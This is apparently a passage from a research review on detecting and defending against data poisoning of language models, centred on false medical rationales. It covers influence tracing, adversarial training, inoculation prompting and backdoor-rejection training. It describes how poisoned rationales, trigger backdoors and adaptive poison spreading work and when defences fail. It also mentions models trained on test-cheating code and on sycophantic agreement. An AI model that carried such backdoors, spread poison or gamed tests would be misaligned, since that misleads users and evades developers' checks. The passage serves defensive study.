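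Now suppose the training loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so that H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying each training gradient by the inverse of H divides the gradient's first number by four.

| Training example | Dot product | With the inverse Hessian | Direction only (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, (1, 2) | 4 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
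| Poisoned, (−3, 1) | −5 | −0.5 | −0.71 |

The poisoned example is harmful by all three scores, but the degree of harm differs from score to score. In a real dataset, such differences change the ranking of examples.

The developer could also pair the question with the wrong answer the model gave. Poisoned examples should then have high positive scores, because they made that answer more likely.

### Tracing the fever attack

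On the medical dataset, the procedure might run as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect data and save several checkpoints.
2. Divide the held-out fever questions into a set for tracing and a set for testing.
3. From the tracing set, choose questions that the original model answered correctly and the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Pair each with the wrong answer.
4. Score all 1,425 training examples against each of these pairs and rank them by their average score.
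5. Remove the highest-ranked examples, fine-tune the original model again on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the fever questions set aside for testing.

The third step matters because as few as 15 of the poisoned model's 52 wrong answers on fever may be new, and the developer would learn little about the poison from tracing the old ones.

The fifth step needs more questions than the medical study had. If half of its 183 questions were set aside for testing, a change in accuracy would have to be almost 9 points to be statistically significant, but the attack lowered accuracy by only 8.2 points.

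A developer could also ask the model to explain its answer, then trace a false sentence in the explanation back to training examples. The score would be based on a whole sentence instead of a single answer letter. This would also be the natural way to trace correct-answer poisoning.

### Early failures on backdoors

The 2024 study by Li and colleagues had discouraging results. They planted backdoors with one, three or five different triggers and checked how often the top-ranked training example contained the same trigger as the test prompt. They also tried representation similarity, which compares the model's hidden states for the training example and the test prompt.

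| Method, on Llama-2-7B | One trigger | Three triggers | Five triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient comparison without the Hessian | 72.0% | 32.7% | 42.6% |
| DataInf | 73.0% | 52.0% | 26.0% |
| Representation similarity | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More triggers mean more ways to be wrong, so some decline is expected, but representation similarity didn't decline at all. In another test, harmful examples made up 8% of the training data. Gradient comparison ranked one of them first 0.1% of the time, compared with 97.7% for representation similarity. Finding all the harmful examples was harder, and even representation similarity placed only about half of them at the top of the ranking on Llama and 16% on Mistral.

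The researchers give three reasons for the failures. Approximations of the Hessian add little useful information, gradients become unstable as training converges, and changes in parameters don't reliably reflect changes in behaviour. To support the last reason, they report that harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, although only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because influence scores depend on the direction of the parameter changes as well as their size.

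### Better rankings for opinions and false facts

In *f-INE* (2025), Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues tried to find the poisoned training examples that gave a model negative opinions of Joe Biden and abortion. They added 50 biased instructions about each subject to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the combined data. They then traced the bias using ten multiple-choice questions per subject.

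LESS averages an example's gradient similarity over the checkpoints. f-INE measures how easily a statistical test could distinguish similarities from batches that include the example from those from batches that leave it out. This helps f-INE identify examples that matter a great deal at only a few checkpoints. One biased story about Biden's childhood scored 2.64 with f-INE, in the top 10%, but only 0.04 with LESS.

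The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions about Biden, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. There were only 50 of these instructions, so about 30 were in the top 20%, which held more than 200 examples. A developer who removed the top 20% would discard about six other examples for each biased instruction about Biden.

If the fever poison ranked equally well, removing the top 20% would take out about 75 poisoned and 210 correct examples. That would leave 50 poisoned examples in a set of 1,140, or 4.4%. This might be enough to stop the attack, since the same kind of poison had almost no effect when it made up 4.6% of the data. With LESS's detection rate, the poisoned share would be 6.1%.

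False facts resemble the fever attack more closely. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed 100 examples that all contained the same error with 900 ordinary instructions. In one dataset, sodium replaced silver as the answer to questions about silver, and in another, Korea replaced Canada. The table shows the average number of poisoned examples among the 100 ranked highest for each test question. A random ranking would average 10.

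| Method, on Llama-3-8B | Sodium for silver | Korea for Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 41.1 | 33.1 |
| TracIn | 41.5 | 37.9 |
| LESS | 21.2 | 25.5 |
| RepT | 98.0 | 88.2 |

RepT combines the hidden state at the end of the prompt with the gradient at the first token of the response, taken with respect to the hidden state instead of the parameters. This works well for short answers, but the first token of a rationale may reveal little about a false claim several sentences later.

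### Correct examples on the same subject

The test on false facts was also easier than it looks. The ordinary instructions were a random sample from a general collection, so probably few of them were about silver or Canada. A method could score well just by finding every example about silver. The medical study's dataset would be an equally easy test because it has no correct fever examples. In an ordinary medical dataset, the same method might pick out correct typhoid examples along with the false ones.

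Influence scores identify training examples that matter to a response, but those examples don't necessarily contain the error. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by retraining small language models on controlled datasets. Highly ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property the researchers were tracing.

The image-recognition study *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem and a possible remedy. In one test, ordinary influence scores for one misclassified image flagged 70.0% of the poisoned training images, but only 3.2% of the flagged images were poisoned. Clean images can also influence a prediction, for instance because they resemble the test image.

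The remedy is to change the test image's label and alter the image slightly, then see which scores fall. The poison's influence depends on the link between the trigger and the false label, so it drops sharply when that link breaks. The influence of most clean images changes less consistently. This raised the detection rate in the same test to 96.9%, and 37.3% of the flagged images were poisoned.

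For text, a developer could score each training example against both the correct and the wrong answer to the same question, then rank the examples by the difference. A correct typhoid example should favour the correct answer, while a poisoned one should favour the wrong answer. Nobody appears to have tried this on false rationales.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether gradients can separate good and bad examples on the same subject. It studied models that became broadly harmful after training on insecure code. The team collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples against those answers.

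For a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for a Qwen model and 50% for guessing. So gradients can connect a bad answer to training examples that share neither its words nor its subject, but the Qwen result is too weak to pick out individual examples.

Reddy and colleagues also removed 20% of a large public fine-tuning dataset, choosing the examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses. When they retrained a Qwen model on the rest, the success rate of one attack on its safety training fell from 47.7% to 37%. When a language model chose the 20% to remove, the rate fell only to 47.3%. No attacker had poisoned this dataset, so the result concerns naturally occurring data that weakens safety.

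### Ranking examples before checking them

A ranking can also reduce the number of training examples that a slower check has to examine. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) uses this approach to defend models that summarise documents. The attacks it studied used no trigger. They paired ordinary documents with summaries that reversed the sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced a demographic bias.

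The defence fine-tunes a model on the suspect data and uses DataInf to measure each example's influence on 1,000 clean documents. It selects the 20% of examples with the largest scores, positive or negative, and runs four checks on them, one for each kind of poison. The check for altered facts, for instance, tests whether the document supports the summary.

Altered facts are the closest of the four to false rationales. When 10% of the data was poisoned, 74% to 81% of these examples fell in the top 20%, depending on the model. After the checks, 88% to 92% of the flagged examples were poisoned.

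The reported detection rates, 86% to 90%, are probably shares of the poison that reached the checks. They can't be shares of all the poison, because the checks cover only the top 20%. If so, the defence caught about 64% to 73% of the altered facts overall.

The same problem affects the test of an adaptive attack that spread the poison evenly over high-, medium- and low-influence examples. The reported detection rate fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, but if only a third of the poison had high influence, the detection rate across all the poison was probably no more than about 25%.

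Once the checks have flagged the poisoned examples, the defence tries to make the model unlearn them. Gradient-ascent unlearning does this by training the model to increase its loss on those examples. This removed 85.3% of the poisoned behaviour and barely reduced summary quality. Retraining from scratch without the flagged examples removed all of it and took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for unlearning, so retraining was the better choice for the models in that comparison. Unlearning may be worth considering for larger models, where retraining takes hours. But *Δ-Influence* reports that a similar method lowered accuracy when the flagged set included many clean examples.

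For medical rationales, a claim check could replace the checks on summaries. Suppose influence scores put 75 of the 125 poisoned examples and 210 correct ones in the top 20%, and the BIOS check performed as it did on medical articles. The developer would remove about 69 poisoned and 118 correct examples, and 4.5% of the remaining examples would be poisoned. Removing the whole top 20% would leave almost the same share but discard 92 more correct examples.

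### Tracing within a rationale

Scoring individual sentences would help a developer repair a rationale instead of discarding it. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, score a sentence by deleting it and measuring how much the example's score changes. They used this method to study useful reasoning habits in clean data, and found that passages exploring another approach after reaching a correct answer helped the model, although they look redundant.

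The same method could show which sentence in a poisoned rationale causes the bad behaviour. A rationale of 50 sentences would need 50 extra calculations, so a developer would probably use it only on examples that already rank high. Kou and colleagues also cut examples off at 4,096 tokens, so a falsehood after that point would get no score.

In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) found that pruning maths rationales by influence score produced better models than pruning by perplexity, at least within one family of models. This is another reason to think that influence scores partly reflect rationale quality.

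The closest evidence on correct-answer poisoning comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) compared the gradient of each attempt with that of trusted worked solutions and discarded attempts whose gradients pointed the other way. Among attempts that reached the correct answer to a maths problem, the discarded ones more often contained flawed reasoning, such as invalid steps that happened to lead to the right result.

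This suggests that a trusted set of rationales can help expose bad reasoning behind a correct answer. But the method also kept some flawed attempts, and the flaws were the model's own mistakes. An attacker's false rationale may resemble a trusted solution much more closely than those attempts did.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Its scores for whole training steps showed when a model had learned, but not which attempts carried the behaviour. Among the steps that changed the model, even a perfect ranking of steps would have reached only 55% to 58% precision, compared with 43% to 47% by chance.

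### What can make a trace fail

The computation required used to be a serious obstacle. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* reports that an influence function took about 20 hours to score examples for a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA, while LESS took 34 minutes. When the researchers trained all the model's parameters, the influence function ran out of memory and LESS took 140 hours. Newer methods need much less computation. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics cards by using only the last four blocks of a small model.

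Scores also vary between training runs. Panda and colleagues found that an image could score high when it came early in a small digit-recognition model's training and much lower when it came later. Across three fine-tuning runs of the language model, f-INE's scores varied 64% less than those of LESS. A developer without f-INE could average the scores from several runs, but this would require more training.

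Bad behaviour is harder to trace when many examples each contribute a little to it. Removing one of 125 false fever rationales would change little, because the other 124 teach similar falsehoods. The rationales' gradients also shrink once the model has learned to predict them, so scores from earlier checkpoints may be more useful.

The detection rate also does not show whether retraining will work. In one image attack, *Δ-Influence* found only 19.4% of the poison, but removing that part stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 80.6% instead left the attack success rate at 100%. Another attack stopped only after nearly all the poison was removed.

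A developer can't trace harm that nobody has noticed. In the Thought-Transfer experiments, a developer who never asked the model for study advice would have had no reason to trace the fictional textbook. A developer who did see the recommendation could find the poisoned rationales faster by searching the dataset for the title than by tracing. Tracing is more useful for attacks like the fever attack, where the wrong answers may share no distinctive phrase with the examples that caused them.

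A trusted test set partly removes the need for a known bad answer, but only for the subjects its questions cover. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that a developer without a trusted set could build one from low-influence training examples. This is circular, because their influence scores already depend on a trusted set. Any poison with low influence would also end up in the new set. The developer therefore still needs to test the model subject by subject.

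## Training on poisoned examples to build resistance

The third defence Xie and colleagues proposed is adversarial training with poisoned examples, which prepares the model for any that filters and influence scores miss.

Researchers use "adversarial training" to mean either making a model learn less from poisoned data or teaching it to recognise and reject corrupted reasoning when answering a question. The first kind would address the fever attack more directly, because that attack changes what the model learns. The best results on corrupted reasoning come from the second kind, and they concern attacks that use a trigger. Nobody appears to have tested either kind on false rationales without a trigger.

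### Adversarial training for images

Adversarial training began as a defence against attackers who slightly alter an image so that a finished model misclassifies it. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, give the standard formulation:

min over θ of E[ max over Δ in S of L(x + Δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x is an image, y is its correct label, L is the loss and E is the average over the data. Δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as shifting every pixel by a small amount. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change, and the outer minimum trains the model to classify the altered image correctly.

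Poisoning is harder to express because the damage appears only after training. The attacker picks a target image xₜ and a wrong label yₜ, then alters some training images xₚ to solve

min over xₚ of L(xₜ, yₜ; θ(xₚ))

where θ(xₚ) is the set of parameters that results from training on the altered data. A low loss means that the trained model gives the target the wrong label. The defender wants this loss to be high but doesn't know the target, so Geiping and colleagues average over possible targets:

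max over Δ in S of E[ min over xₚ of L(xₜ, yₜ; θ(xₚ + Δ)) ]

An exact solution would require training a new model for every candidate poison. The researchers approximate it during ordinary training by repeating three steps for each batch of images:

1. Assign about three quarters of the images to a group to be poisoned, and treat the rest as targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, and slightly alter the images in the poison group so that training on them would push the model towards that label.
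3. Train the model on both groups with their correct labels.

The team ran 20 trials of each main attack. An attack called gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against ordinary models trained from scratch and in none against defended ones. When the victim fine-tuned every layer of an existing model, the success rate of another attack fell from 80% to zero. (With only 20 trials, a true success rate of up to about 17% could still produce no successes.)

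In a test where the victim retrained only the last layer, adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images from 92.0% to 88.6% and lengthened the run from 8 minutes to 40. It also needed a lot of poison to work, as the attack still succeeded 90% of the time when the poison group made up a quarter of each batch, compared with 10% when it made up three quarters. Two older filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, stopped this attack completely and barely changed accuracy. But they failed against backdoors that used a small patch as a trigger, where adversarial training did much better.

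This method doesn't transfer easily to rationales. A slightly altered picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, so the defender can safely train on it with its correct label. In the fever attack, the false text is part of the response the model learns to produce. The defender would have to replace it with a correct rationale, and would then just be training on correct examples. A small change is also hard to define for text. Replacing "continued" with "remittent" alters one word and makes the typhoid rationale false, while a complete paraphrase might leave every claim true.

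### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is a different way to make a language model learn less from bad examples. The developer adds to the training prompts an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, leaves the responses unchanged and fine-tunes as usual. Users later run the model without the instruction. Two teams published the technique in October 2025 under the same main title.

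Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the technique on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on them normally picks up both habits. When the team added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, GPT-4.1 still often answered in capitals but almost always in English.

Their explanation fits how the training loss works. The instruction makes Spanish words more probable before training starts, so the loss on them is lower and training puts less pressure on the model to change how it writes in general.

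The team also tested a backdoor. They mixed 6,000 insecure programs, whose prompts contained a trigger, with 6,000 secure programs. After ordinary fine-tuning, the trigger led to harmful answers even on unrelated subjects. Telling the model that the assistant was malicious only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" largely prevented this. The developer didn't need to know the trigger or which examples were poisoned. Instructions without any mention of a trigger were much less effective.

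In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the technique on four other kinds of bad behaviour. In one experiment, every training example was a program that cheated by passing only the visible test. With two of the four inoculation instructions, a Qwen model still wrote more correct programs than before fine-tuning, presumably because the cheating programs also taught it the format and syntax.

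The main requirement is that the developer knows what behaviour to ask for, but the wording of the instruction also matters. In an experiment on agreeing with users who are wrong, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" became much less effective when the researchers replaced "Behave" with "Respond". They suggest testing instructions before training and choosing the one that most strongly produces the behaviour. Across four tests, the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour before training and how much inoculation helped ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

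A developer who knew the fever examples were poisoned could inoculate against false claims about fever, but deleting those examples would be simpler. Inoculation would be more useful to a developer who suspects false claims but doesn't know which topic they concern. That developer could add a general instruction to every prompt, telling the model to write false medical explanations. In the medical study, this instruction would misdescribe the 91% of the dataset that was correct. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss on their main tests when they inoculated clean data, although doing so made one model worse at following instructions. Nobody appears to have tried such a general instruction on false rationales.

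Another difficulty is that the fever attack targets Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Evidence on whether inoculation prompting works on such models is mixed. Wichers and colleagues got good results with one, even though none of their instructions made it cheat before training. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in three tests where instructions couldn't reliably produce the unwanted behaviour, including one test on a base model.

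Their alternative replaces the instruction with a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. The developer first trains the adapter on examples of the unwanted behaviour, then freezes it and leaves it attached while training a second adapter on the suspect data. The developer then discards the first adapter and keeps the second. This suppressed the unwanted behaviour in all three tests where inoculation prompting did poorly. Across nine tests, the adapters gave a better trade-off on average than the alternatives, but the uncertainty is too large to say by how much.

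To defend against the fever attack, a developer could write false medical rationales and train the first adapter on them. This might work even if the developer doesn't know the attacker's exact claims, as long as false reasoning is similar enough across medical subjects. But the adapter might learn only the particular falsehoods the developer wrote. Riché and colleagues included harmful medical advice in their tests, but measured broad misbehaviour rather than factual errors.

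Behaviour suppressed by inoculation can also return. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used a format from the 90 examples. Of the ten models trained with inoculation, seven did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers put the inoculation instruction back in the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the behaviour back.

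The same team trained models on confidently wrong trivia answers, which are more like false medical claims. Inoculation left some models prone to harmful answers on other subjects when a prompt resembled the training instruction. Adding written reasoning to the training examples reduced but didn't eliminate this problem. An inoculated medical model might therefore answer ordinary fever questions correctly but repeat the attacker's claims when a student asks about common mistakes in diagnosing fever.

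### Teaching a model to name the bad step

The strongest results for recognising corrupted reasoning come from *Critical-CoT*, published in April 2026. It defends against two attacks. For an in-context attack, the attacker puts worked examples containing a trigger and a malicious step into the prompt, and the model copies the pattern when it answers the next question. For a fine-tuned backdoor, the attacker has already trained the model to add the step. The malicious step multiplies the result of a maths problem by an arbitrary number, or moves a multiple-choice answer to the next letter.

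To defend against the in-context attack, the researchers wrote training prompts that contain a corrupted worked example and a new question with the same trigger. The desired response identifies the malicious step, names the trigger and then solves the new question properly. The researchers had a separate model, Qwen3, write these responses after giving it detailed instructions to look for a backdoor. They left the instructions out of the training examples so that the defended model would learn to look for backdoors without being told to.

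For fine-tuned backdoors, each prompt is an ordinary question with an odd phrase inserted but no corrupted reasoning, and the response dismisses the phrase before answering. One test question about selling eggs includes the words "Just so you know". The defended model labels the phrase irrelevant, discards it and solves the problem.

Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on the defensive examples and an equal number of clean ones. The second uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a prompt with a trigger, the preferred response rejects the backdoor and the other response follows it. For a clean prompt, the preferred response simply answers and the other raises a false alarm. The loss for each pair is

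loss = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

Δ⁺ is the increase in the log-probability of the preferred response compared with a frozen reference model, and Δ⁻ is the same quantity for the other response. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred response more probable relative to the other one.

The team used grade-school maths, competition maths and common-sense questions. The table shows how often the malicious step appeared in a model's reasoning, and the defended results are from grade-school maths. The last column shows how the defence affected models without a backdoor.

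| Model | In-context attack, before and after | Fine-tuned backdoor, before and after | Accuracy on clean questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.9% → 0.4% | 97.9% → 0.6% | 93.9% → 91.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 83.7% → 0.6% | 83.8% → 0.3% | 43.4% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% → 0.5% | 98.9% → 0.6% | 97.5% → 96.8% |

These effects are large, accuracy fell only slightly, and about 1,000 training examples were enough for most of the benefit. The defence doesn't repair other damage from the attack, though. Planting the backdoor in GPT-OSS-20B lowered its accuracy on clean maths questions to 74.4%, and after the defence it was 72.8%.

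Existing defences did much worse on GPT-OSS-20B. On grade-school maths, the malicious step appeared 86.7% of the time without a defence. Asking the model to look for contradictions between its reasoning and its answer only reduced this to 63.8%, because the malicious step is consistent with the wrong answer. Removing surprising words from the prompt gave a similar result. Randomly reordering steps and words in the reasoning reduced the rate to 2.2%, but accuracy on clean questions fell to 31.6%.

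The comparison also included fine-tuning on clean examples, which didn't help at all. However, the figures for clean fine-tuning match those for the in-context attack, where the model has no backdoor for it to remove. The researchers don't report how clean fine-tuning alone performs against the fine-tuned backdoor. Their defence includes many clean examples, and even its defensive responses end in correct solutions, so some of the improvement in the fine-tuned case may come from practice at solving problems correctly rather than from learning to spot triggers.

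### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning for a similar purpose in *Thought Purity*. They first built examples in which the reasoning opens with a "suspect" tag, a pair of "harm" tags surrounds the malicious step, and the correct answer follows. The tags mark the part of the reasoning that the model should ignore.

The model then generates several attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The total reward is

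reward = reward for the outcome + reward for the process

The model receives an outcome reward for a correct answer in the right format, and a process reward for raising the warning when a trigger is present and placing the malicious step inside the harm tags.

Xue and colleagues tested only an in-context attack, on three models of about eight billion parameters each. Their revised results give the attack's success rate before and after the defence.

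| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 47.3% → 51.3% | 78.0% → 76.0% | 44.7% → 42.0% |
| Common-sense questions | 27.7% → 25.0% | 69.2% → 68.1% | 37.2% → 31.2% |
| Grade-school maths | 29.4% → 26.0% | 62.8% → 58.9% | 83.8% → 68.4% |
| Yes-or-no factual questions | 38.5% → 34.9% | 90.2% → 88.2% | 68.5% → 22.8% |

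Most of the improvements are small. The one increase, on the letter task, amounts to six of 150 questions and could be chance. Even in the largest drop, on the yes-or-no questions, the share of Llama's answers that matched the attacker's aim fell only from 58.3% to 46.4%.

The defence recovered little of the lost accuracy. The attack lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on grade-school maths from 85.8% to 21.8%, and the defence raised it to 24.5%. Across all models and tests, the defence recovered between 1.4% and 28.9% of the lost accuracy.

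When the researchers rewarded only the outcome, the attack became more successful against Qwen3-8B on all four tests, reaching a 72.9% success rate on grade-school maths. When they also rewarded the process, the attack became slightly less successful on all four. Training a model to get more answers right therefore doesn't reliably make it resistant to corrupted reasoning, and can make it more likely to follow the attacker's pattern.

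Sample outputs help explain the weak results. The model sometimes warned that a question looked suspicious but followed the malicious step anyway. It rarely both warned the user and ignored the step entirely.

*Critical-CoT* reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack to below 1%. Its models were larger and its prompts differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the first stage of *Critical-CoT* also trains the model on complete responses that reject the attack, whereas reinforcement learning depends on the model producing good responses itself. Xue and colleagues suggest supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning for smaller models.

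### Why these defences would probably miss false fever claims

Neither defence would help much against the fever attack, because the poisoned examples contain no trigger. After training, a typhoid question would contain no odd phrase for the model to detect, and the model would answer from what it had learned, including the attacker's claims.

The malicious steps in these tests are also easy to recognise without knowing the subject, because noticing a step that doesn't belong is much easier than checking whether a calculation is right. For example, nothing in a maths problem justifies multiplying the final result by 2.9 because a strange phrase appeared. Llama-2-13B found 97.9% of the malicious steps in grade-school maths examples, even though it could solve only about 42% of the problems.

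A claim that typhoid causes remittent fever is on topic in a rationale about typhoid, so a model can reject it only if it has learned that typhoid usually causes continued fever. Even if the model had learned this, the poisoned training may have weakened that knowledge.

In the medical study's tests, the model also wrote no reasoning before answering, so it had no step to reject. A developer could ask for reasoning before the answer, but the model might then write a false explanation and judge it sound.

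A developer could make the training more relevant by pairing false medical rationales with responses that identify and correct the false claim. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for misleading medical reasoning would be useful for evaluation. Each misleading chain argues for a particular wrong option and comes with the clean version of the question, so a developer can measure how many errors a defence fixes and how many correct answers it spoils. The harder of the benchmark's two sources supplied 301 misleading chains.

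This kind of training would probably help a model resist a misleading passage in its prompt. It is less likely to help with a falsehood the model has already learned, unless the examples cover the same subject. In that case, the benefit might come from the corrections, because a response that explains why typhoid causes continued fever also teaches the correct fact.

### Unfamiliar attacks and false alarms

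A defence that trains on attacks also needs to work on attacks it hasn't seen. *Critical-CoT* reports good results on two triggers it presents as new, an emoticon and the phrase "In arcane parlance". However, its description of the training data lists both among the triggers used there. This may be an error in the description, but it makes the result hard to interpret. A further test with a more natural phrase, "In your opinion", is better evidence. A defended model identified that trigger 97.5% of the time.

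The defence transferred between tasks. Models trained on maths and tested on common sense, or the reverse, still found between 89.9% and 96.6% of the malicious steps, even though the malicious step differs between the two tasks. But both steps are arbitrary changes to a finished answer, and the triggers were the same kind of odd phrase. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't address triggers based on meaning, such as a particular topic. The fever poison is closer to that kind of attack, since its effects depend on the subject of the question.

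The image experiments show more clearly that resistance to one attack may not transfer to another. Geiping and colleagues trained models on images with patches of random noise, which reduced the success of a noise-patch backdoor from 69.9% to 29.8%. When the attacker used a small logo instead, the same training reduced success only from 79.7% to 66.1%. Training with patches cut from other training images reduced both rates to about 26%. It therefore seems important to train on varied, realistic attacks. For rationales, these would be false claims from many subjects, written as fluently as a real attacker's.

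A more suspicious model also raises more false alarms. After the supervised stage of *Critical-CoT* alone, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 13.4% of clean maths questions as attacks, and its accuracy on them fell from 93.9% to 76.5%. Adding the preference stage reduced false alarms to 1.0% and raised accuracy to 91.7%. With the preference stage alone, the model found only 24.3% of the malicious steps. A version that used instructions instead of training was also too suspicious, in one case flagging the words "For Christmas" in a question about toys.

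A false alarm like that does little damage because Christmas doesn't affect the number of toys. The researchers argue that this is generally true of the phrases their model ignores. False alarms can do more damage in medicine, where a detail that seems out of place may be the main clue. A model that ignores a patient's recent holiday, for example, might miss a diagnosis of typhoid. Anyone adapting the method would need to measure false alarms on clinical questions with unusual details, and on rationales that correctly challenge older medical advice.

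### Whether resistance survives more fine-tuning

Developers usually download a model and fine-tune it on their own data, so a defence built into the original model helps them only if it survives this later training. *Critical-CoT* tests the opposite order, in which the attacker plants the backdoor first and the developer then trains the defence.

Training on poisoned examples may not protect a model during later supervised fine-tuning. A model that has learned to write "this step is false" cannot write it while training on a poisoned rationale, because the software supplies the target tokens. Resistance could even make the model learn more from the rationale, since improbable tokens produce larger gradients. Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach and makes the unwanted text more probable.

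Adversarial training of image models left some lasting protection. Geiping and colleagues gave a defended model to a victim who retrained its last layer on poisoned data without a defence. The attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 100% for an ordinary model and 10% when the defence continued during retraining. But fine-tuning a language model, even with LoRA, usually changes its behaviour at many layers, which gives the poison more ways to take effect.

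In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated harmful fine-tuning while training a language model and adjusted the model so that its safeguards would survive such fine-tuning later. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the fine-tuning procedure could defeat the protection. Both studies concern dangerous knowledge and harmful requests. Protecting medical facts may be harder, because the developer wants the model to keep learning medicine while resisting false claims about it.

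Even medical fine-tuning without poisoned data may weaken a model's ability to handle conflicting information. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version. In a test involving contradictions, the fine-tuned version went wrong in 12 cases where the best model stayed correct, and the original went wrong in 8 such cases. The difference is small and comes from one pair of models, but it suggests that developers should retest resistance after every round of fine-tuning.

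Defensive training also has problems when the attacker acts first. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training could teach a backdoored model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour disappeared from ordinary tests but remained when the trigger was present. Dubiński and colleagues have since found a similar pattern after training on ordinary good examples. Bad behaviour almost vanished from standard tests but was about ten times as common when prompts resembled the original bad data. *Critical-CoT* gives more encouraging results, since its defended models rarely followed the backdoor even when the trigger was present. But its tests used the kinds of trigger that the defence trains on, so they don't rule out backdoors that respond to other kinds.

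A small experiment on the fever attack could test defensive training both before and after poisoning. A developer could train one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to reject false medical reasoning before fine-tuning it on the poisoned dataset, and give another copy the same two stages in reverse order. A third copy would get the same number of ordinary correct medical examples in place of the defensive ones, to show whether learning to reject bad reasoning adds anything. None of the defensive examples should mention fever, because they could then simply teach the right answers.

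## Adding correct examples and retraining after the attack

Developers can also use ordinary correct examples to counter poisoned data. They can mix these examples into the suspect data, so that the model learns the truth along with the falsehood, or train the model on them later to undo what it has learned from the poison. Neither approach requires finding the poisoned examples, so it doesn't matter how well the attacker has disguised them.

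In the fever study, adding correct fever examples recovered about half of the accuracy lost to poisoning. Later training on general clean data had no measurable effect on the Thought-Transfer attack.

### How correct examples compete with false ones

Suppose the typhoid question appears in a dataset k times with the correct answer and m times with the poisoned one. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p and the poisoned one 1 − p, the loss on those answers is

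loss = −k log p − m log(1 − p)

The training loss is lowest when p = k/(k + m), where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer, k is the number of correct copies and m is the number of poisoned copies. With three correct copies and one poisoned copy, training pushes the model towards a probability of 75% for the correct answer. The poison still has some effect, but a model that picks its most probable answer will get the question right.

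Real datasets rarely repeat a question, so a correct example helps only as far as the model generalises from it to other questions. If the attacker planted a false rationale about typhoid, a correct rationale about typhoid directly opposes it, but one about malaria may do little. The developer also doesn't know which subject the attacker chose, so the correct examples have to cover every subject that matters.

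### Correct fever examples

Xie and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the correct examples on other subjects with correct ones about fever, while keeping the totals at 125 poisoned and 1,300 correct examples. The poisoned share stayed at 8.8%, so dilution can't explain any improvement.

| Correct fever examples | Fever accuracy | Fever questions right, out of 183 (calculated) | Accuracy on other questions |
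|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6% | 131 | 78.9% |
| 50 | 70.5% | 129 | 78.7% |
| 100 | 72.7% | 133 | 80.0% |
| 150 | 74.3% | 136 | 80.3% |
| 200 | 73.8% | 135 | 80.5% |
| 400 | 75.4% | 138 | 80.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered 146 fever questions correctly (79.8%). The recovery is partial and uneven. The first and last rows differ by 3.8 points, less than the roughly 6 needed for statistical significance on a test this small. The overall trend is better evidence that the correct fever examples helped. If they had no effect, the six scores would be in random order, and only about one ordering in 60 would rise this steadily.

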